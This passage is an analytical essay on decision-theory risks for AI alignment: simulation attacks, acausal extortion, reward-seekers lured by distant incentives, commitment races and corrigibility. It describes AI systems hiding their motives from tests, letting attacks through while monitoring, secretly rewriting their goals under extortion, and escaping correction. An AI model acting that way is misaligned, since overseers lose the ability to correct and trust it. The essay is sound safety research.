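Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, agrees with Dai that the problems are very important, but doesn't think they make alignment much harder. He expects an aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. People could ask it a question and get a map of the possible answers, with serious objections to each, responses to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend lifetimes filling in one small part of such a map, and their successors cannot fully trust that part, because humans make errors and checking philosophy takes nearly as long as writing it.

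Dai objects that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth level alone has 59,049 arguments. Somebody has to judge which branches are worth exploring, and philosophers who have read the same literature still draw different conclusions from it. People short of time may also be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for them.

Thornley's assistant would be much safer than a system that acts on its own decision theory. But to produce a map that a person could read, it would have to leave out nearly everything, and what it left out would depend on its attitudes, even if it never stated them. Developers might also fail to build the assistant that Thornley imagines. Oesterheld showed that an agent rewarded for results can end up acting on its own decision theory instead of its overseer's.

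Thornley also considers the problems very intractable. To understand one properly, a researcher has to read and think hard about at least ten papers and probably write something as long as a book, and even then may not reach a confident answer. In population ethics and decision theory, proofs show that every possible answer has some unpleasant implication. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the main questions of ethics in *On What Matters* and persuaded very few philosophers. Thornley seriously considered working on such questions but chose other work for reasons like these.

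The difficulty of these problems doesn't by itself favour deferral. Thornley says that if he expected a big benefit from solving them before transformative AI, their difficulty would be another reason to slow down. He is more optimistic than Dai about waiting for help from smart AI systems. His point about difficulty is a strong objection to requiring finished answers before a handoff, but a weaker one to DiGiovanni's position, because philosophers who will never agree about Newcomb's problem might still agree that an AI system should not take irreversible actions based on its own answer.

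### If there are no right answers

A commenter on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that people may be making philosophy up from their prior beliefs and environment, and that there is no "right way" to do it, just as there are no "right preferences". Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

Another commenter argued that if there are no right answers, people have more reason to decide which approaches they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves. This may seem surprising, since nobody can get a question wrong if it has no right answer, but the first commenter thought it was not an unreasonable position.

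The second commenter has a point. If philosophical questions have correct answers and good reasoners tend to find them, AI systems that start from different attitudes should reach roughly the same conclusions, and a bad start would only delay them. If there are no correct answers, two systems could reason flawlessly from different starting points and never agree. Better reasoning would not bring them to agree, because neither would have made a mistake. People would still care about the difference if one system paid extortionists and the other refused.

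Adelstein's essay gives the best response in defense of deferral. If the truth in some area depends on our attitudes, it should be easier for AI systems to find, because what people would care about under given conditions can be checked. A corrigible system could investigate this or ask people.

Deferring to what people would endorse on reflection works as long as different ways of reflecting give the same answer. A few hours of thought, which is where Christiano would start, and a thousand years of debate might produce opposite verdicts on Newcomb's problem. People would endorse either verdict depending on how they reflected, so somebody has to choose which one counts. If people leave that choice to an AI system as well, it will choose using the attitudes it already has.

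## Whether simulation and extortion errors can be corrected in time

An AI system that starts out with a mistaken attitude does less harm if people can find and correct its mistakes. In the comments on Arbital's page about the environment attack, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far this is possible. In this attack, a distant superintelligence runs so many copies of an AI that the AI concludes it is probably one of them.

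### A few errors or thousands

Christiano splits the problem into a weak regime and a strong one. In the weak regime, the AI makes a small number of errors because of what it believes about simulations. People correct each error, which limits the total damage. The correction can be as direct as pressing a real button, so nobody has to persuade the AI that it is on Earth. In the strong regime, the AI is so sure it is in a simulation (say, 99.999%) that it could make tens of thousands of errors.

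In the weak regime, designers still have to make sure that even a few errors can't do serious damage, which he called "still a very hard constraint". The same error can occur at once in every part of the AI that makes predictions, and it can persist until a person steps in. But he thought designers would face much the same constraint for less weird reasons. For example, a bug in a software update can reach thousands of machines before anyone reports it.

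Christiano said the strong regime would be "very dire", but he classified it as a failure of learning. An AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should have learned the general principle that it isn't in one.

A calculation supports him. Suppose the AI starts out 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and thinks a simulator would change the result of any task half the time. Each ordinary result then halves the odds that it is in a simulation. The odds start at 99,999 to 1 and are below even after 17 ordinary results. An AI that learns from its failed predictions in this way would leave the strong regime long before its ten-thousandth error.

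### If the copies really exist

Yudkowsky asked whether these are errors at all, since the superintelligence might really run the copies. The AI would then be right to think it was probably one of them, and correcting false beliefs would not help.

The superintelligence would also control what the copies see. In the calculation above, the AI recovers because it expects a simulator to interfere half the time. A patient simulator would give its copies the same tasks, results and corrections that people give the AI on Earth until the moment that matters, such as the day the AI chooses a design for its successor. If the AI expects this, everything it has seen so far is equally likely on Earth and in a simulation, so its odds of being in a simulation stay the same however many times people have corrected it.

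The starting odds therefore matter a great deal, and Christiano thought the attack assumes bad ones. In his view, an AI that gives equal weight to every observer it might be, as Elga's rule requires, has already failed badly at learning. He also thought that calling such beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy.

Christiano contrasted this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might explain its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. AIXI competes with every other predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. A simple explanation starts with a fair share of the weight, and running more copies does not reduce it. Christiano was willing to debate whether AIXI would put the probability of being in a simulation at 50% or 99.999%, but not whether it would go as high as a figure he wrote out with more than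 twenty nines. He expected existing AI techniques wouldn't accept the simulation argument with extreme confidence either.

If he is right, an attacker can't make the AI nearly certain that it is a copy by running more copies, but it may not need to. Suppose the AI gains 1 unit of value by obeying the simulator if it is a copy, and loses some value by obeying if it is on Earth. At a 50% probability of being a copy, it obeys if the loss is below 1 unit. At 99.999%, it obeys if the loss is below 99,999 units. Even a small probability can be enough when the AI would lose almost nothing by obeying, as with Nelson's rogue AI.

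Christiano is probably right that a trained system need not count observers equally. But Yudkowsky's objection still matters for safety, because people can't rely on evidence to correct the AI if the copies get the same evidence.

### How much damage gets through

An invented example shows what limits the damage in the weak regime. One real system has 999,999 copies and thinks it is almost certainly one of them, but only the real system can harm people on Earth. The number of copies affects what the system believes, while the damage depends on three other numbers:

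damage = real systems × errors before correction × harm per error

Suppose an ordinary error costs $10,000.

| Situation | Real systems | Errors before correction | Harm per error | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers step in quickly | 1 | 3 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| The system learns after a hundred errors | 1 | 100 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| The system hardly learns | 1 | 30,000 | $10,000 | $300 million |
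| Many systems make the same errors at once | 50,000 | 3 | $10,000 | $1.5 billion |
| The first error is irreversible | 1 | 1 | No clear limit | No clear limit |

Correcting errors quickly limits their number, but doesn't help if the first error gives an attacker control of the developer's computers, since the attacker could then prevent any correction.

Correction also helps less if many systems fail together. Developers run the same model in many places, and an argument that convinces one instance will probably convince the others. If developers make one system act first while the other 49,999 wait for people to check the result, the damage from three errors falls back to $30,000. Software companies already release updates to a few users first for the same reason.

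A patient simulator defeats this precaution too. If the copies receive the same corrections as the real system until a moment the simulator has chosen, the system makes no errors during testing or its first months of use. Overseers then have nothing to correct and may reasonably conclude that the system is safe. Its first error comes at the chosen moment, when an error does the most harm. Because accidents happen at good times and bad, past accidents are some guide to how much harm the next one will do, but they are a poor guide to the harm from a deliberately timed attack.

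The limit therefore has to come from advance restrictions on what any single action can do, for example by requiring people to approve every irreversible action. This works only if those people can still judge well. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that a system trained to get high ratings may propose actions so optimised for approval that merely looking at them distorts a person's judgement. Some researchers consider this a fatal flaw in such training.

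### Extortion

Errors about extortion are harder to correct. In an example on Arbital, a paperclip maximiser demands that an AI rewrite its own goals and hide the change. Giving in once is enough to prevent people from correcting the error. An extortionist who can demand anything has good reason to make a demand like this.

The AI can't learn much from experience either. If it wrongly expects a simulator to change its results, it finds out when the ordinary results arrive. But a distant mind would carry out its threat where nobody on Earth could see. The AI would observe the same thing whether it gave in or refused, and would never discover that a threat was empty, so its overseers have to teach it to refuse.

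Correction can discourage threats, because extortionists who expect people to stop the AI before it gives in have no reason to threaten it. But when a threat takes few resources to make, even a very small chance of success can justify it. A human blackmailer who spends $1,000 on a demand for $100,000 should give up once the chance of being paid falls below 1%. If a superintelligence can run its copies with a billionth of the resources it hopes to gain, overseers would have to bring its chance of success below one in a billion, which no realistic system of oversight could guarantee.

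In Christiano's example, where an extortionist uses copies of an AI's memory manager to make the AI forget a critical fact, the damage depends on whether anyone can restore the fact in time. If the memory manager only marks facts for deletion, and a separate program erases them a month later, overseers have a month to notice. But a missing fact is hard to notice. If the forgotten fact is that an account belongs to an intruder, and the AI gives that account access the same afternoon, the month's delay doesn't help.

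*Abstract approval-direction* suggests a partial remedy. Designers could treat every internal decision as an action, so that the overseer's judgement would also govern the deletion. The system would have to predict most of these judgements, because nobody could review thousands of deletions a day.

According to Arbital, distant minds pose no danger to an agent that can't model them or consider logical decision theories. This limitation protects a simple memory manager, but not an agent built on a language model that writes its own notes and decides which ones to keep, because the part of that agent that manages memory can understand the threat.

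Extortion is therefore the clearest exception to deferral. People can leave open why it is rational to refuse a threat, but an AI needs some policy on threats as soon as it can understand one. Overseers could start with a crude policy, training the AI never to act on a threat from anyone whose existence people on Earth cannot confirm, and to report any reasoning that recommends doing so. The condition has to refer to what people can confirm, because an AI that thinks it is a copy will regard whoever is simulating it as nearby. The rule would leave people free to decide about ordinary threats, such as a demand from criminals who have stolen a hospital's records.

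It isn't always clear what counts as a threat, though. "I will help you if you help me" is an offer if the speaker would otherwise have left you alone, but closer to a threat if the speaker was going to help you anyway. An early AI system could avoid having to tell them apart by refusing offers as well as threats. People would miss out on any benefits of acausal trade in the meantime, but they could still take it up later if it turned out to be valuable.

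### Critch's argument that clear reasoning removes the danger

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks people worry too much about acausal threats. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that acausal trade involves no powerful information hazards (ideas that are dangerous to know) that "stand up to clear and circumspect reasoning". People had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of others they knew. He blames this harm mostly on writing that focuses too much on the worst possible trades.

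Stories about these trades often have one civilisation simulate another, which simulates the first one simulating it, and so on. Critch points out that the two can reason about each other instead, which takes far less computing power and avoids the endless regress. He uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* mean "everyone keeps to the norm", and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. The lemma assumes

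□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*,

which means that everyone will keep to the norm if it is provable that a proof of *x* would guarantee *x*. The rest takes only a few steps:

1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well. This is a matter of plain logic, so anyone who could prove *x* could also prove □*x* → *x*. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives □*x* → *x*.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*) holds.
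4. By the assumption, *x* follows.

Critch thinks that if agents can settle on norms by argument, they should work out what distant civilisations in general would value rather than concentrate on trading with one distant mind at a time, because many civilisations can then reward them for the same act. Civilisations can also agree to refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo.

Critch expects the most widely shared norms to concern respect for boundaries. For instance, a civilisation should get our consent before it invades our surroundings with copies of itself, and anyone allowed to influence another's beliefs should make those beliefs truer. A superintelligence that carried out the environment attack would violate the second norm. If such norms are common, an AI that takes all distant minds into account has less reason to obey a single extortionist, because other minds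 may disapprove if it gives in.

Critch's claim is less reassuring about early AI systems than about careful philosophers, because it depends on clear and circumspect reasoning, which people can't yet count on from an AI that has only just encountered the argument. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms, and says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety. He also agreed with a commenter that humanity is too unprepared for existing norms to make much difference to how it settles into a new equilibrium. A mind powerful enough to fear nobody might also ignore the norms, since it would have little reason to respect an embargo, and one such mind could be enough to mount an attack.

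### Rewards from a distance

The same kind of error can happen without aliens. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes a version that fits current training methods. A reward-seeker is an AI system that wants high scores from its training process, whatever its developers meant the scores to encourage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that training could produce one because wanting reward is a simple goal that works in every training task and doesn't require a long-term plan that makes reward useful for something else.

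Researchers usually assume that a reward-seeker responds only to its developers' rewards. Mallen asks what happens if other people make competing offers. A rival country could announce that it will one day reward AI systems that helped it, or commit to running many copies of a system in simulated deployments where helping that country earns a reward. Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give, but they can't prevent others from making these offers. A system that responded to them might hide its bad tendencies or let an attack through while monitoring another system, even if its developers had made no mistake in training it.

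Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that adversaries could influence such systems without communicating with them. Rewarding past helpers would take so few resources that a system might expect whoever ends up in power to do it. If it expected someone other than its developers to end up in power, it might start to work against its developers. *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a related speculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI with only short-term goals believes that a future AI has already taken over and is simulating it to reward it for helping with the takeover.

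All of this could happen in a system that follows causal decision theory (CDT). Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers will probably behave as CDT recommends, because ordinary reinforcement learning selects actions that cause high reward. Such a system would defect against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could still help a future government that will check the records and pay, since its help would cause the payment. If it thinks it may be a simulated copy, it can likewise expect its action to cause a reward inside the simulation. Developers therefore can't avoid this problem by ensuring that a system reasons causally.

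The payment is the weakest step in the argument. Once a government or an AI has won, it may gain nothing more by rewarding those who helped it, and a winner that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would often keep the money. A low price makes payment easier but doesn't give the winner a reason to pay. A country might have a reason if it had bound itself by law or wanted people to believe its next promise.

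Mallen recognises that immediate rewards shaped these systems, which is some reason to expect them to ignore distant ones. But distant incentives will probably not conflict with immediate ones, and could drive behaviour where the immediate ones are weak. Overseers might then see good behaviour on every task they score. Redwood Research expects outside incentives to be most salient in the highest-stakes work, because many people would want to influence the system there. The errors would therefore be concentrated in the work where correction is most likely to come too late.

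Ordinary reward-seekers should be easier to catch than systems that expect a future winner to reward them. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an "honest test", in which developers give a system full control of its training process in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A system that wants reward now has every reason to do so if it believes the test is honest, while one waiting for a later reward has a reason to hide its motives.

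Researchers have begun to test whether training produces reward-seekers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) used invented documents to teach models what their grader liked and what another authority, such as users or the law, liked. They tracked whom the models preferred to please at different stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the reward-seeking effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This is mildly reassuring about one model, but the test concerns preferences about a grader close at hand, and a model could care a great deal about its grader while ignoring promises from a future government.

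Redwood Research suggests several precautions. Developers could give a reward-seeker most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, which would make outside offers less tempting. They could train copies of a system in situations that look identical but have rewards designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. They could also monitor a system's written reasoning and reject any output that relies on outside incentives. Finally, they could convince the system that its developers will stay in control. This might involve teaching it something false, which could make its strategic advice worse, so Redwood Research would mainly consider this option for systems that monitor other systems.

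Developers can take these precautions without first deciding what probability a system should assign to being a copy, which supports Christiano's view that straightforward safeguards can solve much of the problem. But developers have to take them before the system finds a distant reward worth pursuing. A monitor that checks the system's reasoning can help only if the system writes the relevant thought down.

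## Whether early commitments would be irreversible

An AI system that binds itself to a rule about threats decides every later case in advance, whereas giving in to a threat is a single bad decision. If the binding works, nobody can change the rule after thinking harder about it. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could face pressure to bind themselves early, while they still understand little about the agents they will have to deal with.

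### The race to commit

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3 each | 1 for her, 5 for him |
| She goes straight | 5 for her, 1 for him | 0 each |

If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, he can swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0, so he swerves and she gets 5. He could have done the same to her, so each wants to be first. If they both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash and both get 0.

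When neither can see what the other has done, she has to guess. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to him swerving. Going straight is worth 5*q* to her, and swerving is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, so going straight is better whenever *q* is above one third. If *q* is 0.8, going straight is worth 4 and swerving 2.6, so she commits to going straight. If he thinks the same about her, he commits too, and they crash.

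Later it occurs to her that some drivers never swerve, and she decides she should have put *q* at 0.2. Going straight is then worth 1 and swerving 1.4, so she would like to swerve, but she can't because she no longer has a steering wheel.

Kokotajlo thinks that "consequentialists" are prone to such races. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options, not how those options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

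The winner is the agent that commits "first", meaning before it has learned of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, and two that never meet could still race if each can predict the other. Because an agent can learn about an opponent just by thinking about it, it also has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

### Many commitments at once

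An updateless agent's policy covers every situation it might meet, including threats from minds it has not yet imagined, so adopting one is a much broader commitment than throwing out the steering wheel in a single game of chicken. Kokotajlo therefore compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. Consequentialists have a strong incentive to go updateless as soon as possible, because agents that can predict them will then have to adapt to their policy. But all these commitments depend on what the agent happened to believe when it went updateless. Kokotajlo says that when he first heard of updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

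Even commitments made for good reasons can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. The systems use different standard accounts of a fair bargain to decide what counts as bullying. The first uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the second uses the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose they have $90 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree, and the second system has no use for more than $45. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives $60 and the second $30. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each receives $45. If the first system insists on $60 and the second on $45, their demands add up to $105, and each sees the other as a bully. They could end up at war many years after making the commitments.

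People can seldom bind themselves irreversibly. An AI system could do so by altering its code, and Kokotajlo expects other agents to find such a commitment much easier to believe than a person's. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people and care less about their reputation.

Corrigible systems are a partial exception. If overseers can retrain a system at any time, its promise to go straight in a game of chicken means little, because they could make it swerve. This protects people against a system's rash commitments, but it also gives the system a reason to escape correction if its goals favour hard bargaining. People can also make binding commitments themselves. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) mentions deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries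 to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. If the binding were strong enough, such a subagent could keep following its instructions after the people who deployed it changed their minds.

### Whether competent agents would race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into commitment races. In his example, two players divide $10 and get nothing if they cannot agree. He thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player demands $6 and seems committed to it, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding $6, however early they do it.

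Dai answered that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would have to look like.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*](2023), calls this kind of rule the Fair Policy. It deters an opponent who chooses a demand by working out how the fair player will respond. But an opponent might refuse to do that for the same reason the fair player refuses to adapt to the opponent, which is to avoid being exploitable. If the opponent is already bound to demand $6, the fair player's refusals only cost both of them money. The fair player gets $4 five times out of six, or about $3.33 on average,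 instead of the $4 it would get by always accepting.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates its opponent. It can also choose a commitment that doesn't turn a small disagreement into a disaster. In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each and lose only 6% of the pie.

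The same rule does much worse when the demands are less compatible. If both agents demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand more than two thirds, neither gets anything. The post's author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this, but soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. An agent could decide to yield to any opponent that had committed without knowing that the agent would yield. This exception would not seem to encourage anyone to commit, but it would mean that committing early and blindly was beneficial.

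Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic and expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these problems better than people do. He is less sure about the first systems people will build, which might start with a crude theory of rationality and get caught in a race before they could improve it. He also suggests that such systems could themselves put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until they had found a good way to bargain.

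### Open-minded updatelessness

Agents that commit early could still leave room for ideas they have not had yet. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a way to do this in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They start by distinguishing being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. Ordinary updating changes the probabilities of possibilities an agent already has in mind, so it doesn't specify what the agent should do when it thinks of a new one.

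When a closed-minded updateless agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it ignores it and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one revises its prior to include the probability it should have given the possibility if it had thought of it at the start. From then on, it follows the policy that would have been best under the revised prior, as far as its past actions allow.

The driver in the game of Chicken could use this method if her commitment was in how she makes decisions and she still had a steering wheel. She originally estimated that 80% of drivers swerve, but that covered only ordinary drivers. If she decides her prior chance of meeting a driver who never swerves should have been 75%, her revised value of *q* is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and she swerves. She is still following the policy that looks best from before the game, but with a better idea of who might be in the other car. This differs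 from simply backing down when she sees the other driver coming.

The driver's choice depends on how she revises the prior. If she considers the two kinds of driver equally likely, *q* is 0.4. Going straight is then worth 2 and swerving 1.8, so she goes straight. Macé and colleagues do not say which rule she should use. One popular proposal is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities, but this doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. She could keep the ratio of swerving to non-swerving among ordinary drivers at four to one and still end up either going straight or swerving.

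Open-mindedness also has a drawback, which Macé and colleagues demonstrate with their own version of Chicken. A predictor foresees how a driver called Alice will respond, then moves first. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would go straight regardless, and goes straight if she would swerve in response. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

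Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always goes straight, her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she backs down whenever the predictor goes straight, she gets −1 against either kind of predictor, because a normal one foresees this and goes straight, as a crazy one does. So backing down is better when *p* is above one tenth.

Suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees a predictor go straight. If her revised prior puts *p* at 0.2, always going straight would have been worth −2, so she backs down and gets −1. But a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight to make her think of crazy predictors. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from that predictor.

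Macé and colleagues show that no method can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always choose the best policy given the revised prior. They define one version of open-mindedness for each aim, and prefer the version that follows the revised prior even though other agents can sometimes exploit it. They reason that Alice is doing what she would have chosen if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning.

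Kokotajlo was not convinced that this solved his problem. If agents revise their priors when somebody surprises them, others can race to surprise them. An agent could threaten an open-minded opponent in a way the opponent had never considered, and the opponent would then conclude that it should have planned to give in. A commenter defended the proposal by replying that this only gives others a reason to make agents aware of things they would have wanted to know about beforehand. That is a good answer to the worry about ignorant commitments, but a much weaker one to the worry about extortion, because an extortionist may be willing to explain the situation to its target.

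Kokotajlo also thought that the problem recurs for logical knowledge, meaning knowledge of facts that an agent can work out by thinking. Suppose an agent first learns of a mathematical statement by reading its proof. To revise its prior, the agent has to decide how likely it should have considered the statement before it knew the proof, and there is no accepted way to do this. Another program's behavior can also be a logical fact, since an agent with the code could work it out without observing the program. So even an agent that never updates on its observations could discover an opponent's commitment just by thinking, and would still have a reason to commit before thinking.

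The proposal's defenders regard this as a difficulty for every decision theory that needs logical priors. They may be right, but developers still can't rely on the repair. An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### Whether an agent can both learn and bargain well

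Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the difficulty is more general. An agent that adapts to what it learns can avoid crashes, but others can manipulate it. Refusing to adapt makes it harder to manipulate, but it may then be acting on a bad guess. Soto gives the example of a Counterfactual Mugging in which the coin is replaced by whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that expects to play this game has a reason not to let its choice depend on the digit, although knowing more mathematics is useful for almost everything else.

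Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then decided which information to use, others could still exploit that decision, because it would depend on what the agent had learned. An agent that made the decision without using the information would again be committing in ignorance.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything. It reacts to information as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't harm it. Soto agreed, and said that his picture of agents scared of information was a caricature. But the past self still has to decide in advance which information should change the agent's behaviour, and no rule for deciding this works whatever the agent believes. Two updateless agents with different priors can therefore both follow their policies perfectly and still crash.

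Greater intelligence does not necessarily help. Soto points out that improving at Go makes it easier to beat a person but not a copy of yourself, because the copy improves too. More capable agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also to trick one another. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

One commenter suggested that agents should update on what they compute but not on what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to stop thinking and could still cooperate in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, but they would lose out in games like the one about the digit of pi, which the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted that anyone could sharply separate computation from observation, and warned that agents who ignored the rule might exploit those who followed it. The rule still looks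 like a reasonable compromise for an early AI system. Missing some gains is much better than having a reason not to think, so long as overseers have separately trained the system to refuse threats.

Soto grants that the beliefs that lead an agent to commit rashly may be rare. He worries most about the early period, when a system might still hold some very strange beliefs. People who saw a new AI system about to make a naive commitment could help by teaching it something they were already fairly sure was safe to know.

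### Honouring commitments that nobody made

Those who favour deferral can reply that most of the hurry is unnecessary, because a wise agent can act later as it would have committed to act. Soares gives this answer for logical decision theories, using a story from Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict his actions offers him a lift to town if he will pay on arrival. A purely causal reasoner would have nothing to gain by paying once they reached the cash machine, so the driver foresees that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. Soares says that he would pay without having committed to anything, because when he imagines not paying at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert.

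An agent that reasons like this doesn't need to bind itself in advance, so it can take its time. Greenblatt applied the idea to a kind of insurance between civilisations. Those that kept control of their AI systems would give a small part of their resources to AI systems that had taken over elsewhere, in exchange for sparing the people there. He argued that nobody has to work out the details now, because it would be enough for people to make good choices later if they are among the survivors.

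Soares was sceptical of this deal. He argued that a competent civilisation would not want to join a group that was likely to fail, and compared the deal to sharing a cancer insurance policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that you might well want to join the policy at age ten, before you knew whether you would smoke. The two largely agree that an agent can honour a bargain it never explicitly made, but disagree about which bargains a competent agent would have wanted to make. Soares also admits that nobody yet has a good account of how to set aside logical knowledge when deciding.

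Christiano took a similar view when Dai suggested that some acausal opportunities lose much of their value if people wait. Christiano agreed that waiting loses something, but he didn't see any particular way in which people were losing a lot. He felt strongly that people should make the trades they would have made from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing their own position, and he didn't think this required staying ignorant. He also expected later acausal trade to restore most but not all of the gains.

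This is a good answer to the worry about committing too late, since the hitchhiker can pay a debt he never formally agreed to. But it doesn't help an agent that has committed too early, like the driver who threw out her steering wheel and can't get it back by becoming wiser. If Soares and Christiano are right, their argument is mainly a reason for early AI systems to make as few binding commitments as possible.

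Waiting is safe only if other agents expect the right behaviour from an agent that has made no commitment. DiGiovanni considers this a big assumption. Agents normally do well by using everything they know, so an agent facing a critical bargain would have to overcome a strong habit and work out what it would have wanted beforehand. Other agents would also have to expect it to do this. Even then, two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands face the original game of Chicken. Each has reason to go straight if it expects the other to swerve, and they may not have started with the same expectations.

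### What DiGiovanni would defer

DiGiovanni replied to a commenter that people could safely leave some of these questions for later, but fewer than the commenter suggested. He gave several reasons for working on them now.

Commitment races are subtle, and an AI system that is good at other things may not be good at handling them. It could be excellent at solving problems alone, or at getting agents with a shared aim to work together, and still have little experience with opponents who want different outcomes. If early systems might get into commitment races, DiGiovanni thinks it would be complacent to assume that the systems will understand these races better than human specialists do.

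People could also make the mistake themselves and build it into early systems. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer who trains a system to follow the Fair Policy and adds no other safeguards. Somebody has to know enough to advise against doing so. This argument is perhaps his most persuasive, because it holds however wise later AI systems become. It requires only that developers determine how early systems bargain, which they will do even if they never think about the subject.

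He also wants to know how likely things are to go wrong when AI systems rationally follow their incentives. People could use the answer to decide how cautiously to deploy even a system that is trying to do what they want. Christiano has given a similar reason for doing alignment research that AI systems could mostly take over later.

DiGiovanni ranks his remaining reasons lower, though he is unsure about some of them. One, which is close to his argument about wisdom concepts, is that AI systems may not converge on a single correct decision theory before the most important decisions, and could then take risks that seem reckless to the people they serve. Since people disagree about decision theory too, he proposes a modest minimum. He would tell aligned systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems when they may have to act without consulting anyone, and make sure that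 the people they do consult understand the issues.

Another reason is that alignment might only partly succeed. If developers can influence a system's goals and priors without fully controlling them, they might still make dangerous commitments less attractive to it. Knowing which kinds of bargaining failure are likely would help them judge how much effort this deserves.

DiGiovanni's last reason is that some good commitments may have to become credible before it is too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. In the game of Chicken, for example, the drivers could fit bumpers that raise each driver's payoff from a crash from 0 to 0.9. Every combination of choices would then turn out at least as well as before. But the bumpers also make going straight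 more tempting, because it is now the better choice whenever the other driver swerves with a probability above about 5%, compared with 33% before.

The bumpers are therefore safe only if both drivers promise to drive as they would have without them, and each can trust the other's promise. DiGiovanni expects such promises to be hard to verify, because they concern what someone would have done in different circumstances. People who leave bargaining strategy to later AI systems may still need to start building that trust now and avoid commitments that would rule out such safeguards.

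## Whether each generation of AI would improve the next one's judgement

An AI system with poor judgement can do lasting harm, even if it makes no binding commitments, by passing that judgement on to its successors. Each system will help to design the next, and people may understand less of the work each time. Those who favour deferral hope that the first system will be good enough to make each later one better.

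### The basin of corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) starts from the premise that an agent normally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successor will probably inherit the distortion. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it has those preferences slightly wrong, it at least knows that the overseer would want its approximation to improve.

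Suppose an AI assistant wrongly believes that its overseer cares more about cheap hotels than quiet ones. If finding cheap hotels has become the assistant's own goal, it will train its successor to look for bargains. A corrigible assistant will instead train its successor to find out what the overseer likes, and the mistake will disappear soon after the overseer complains about the noise.

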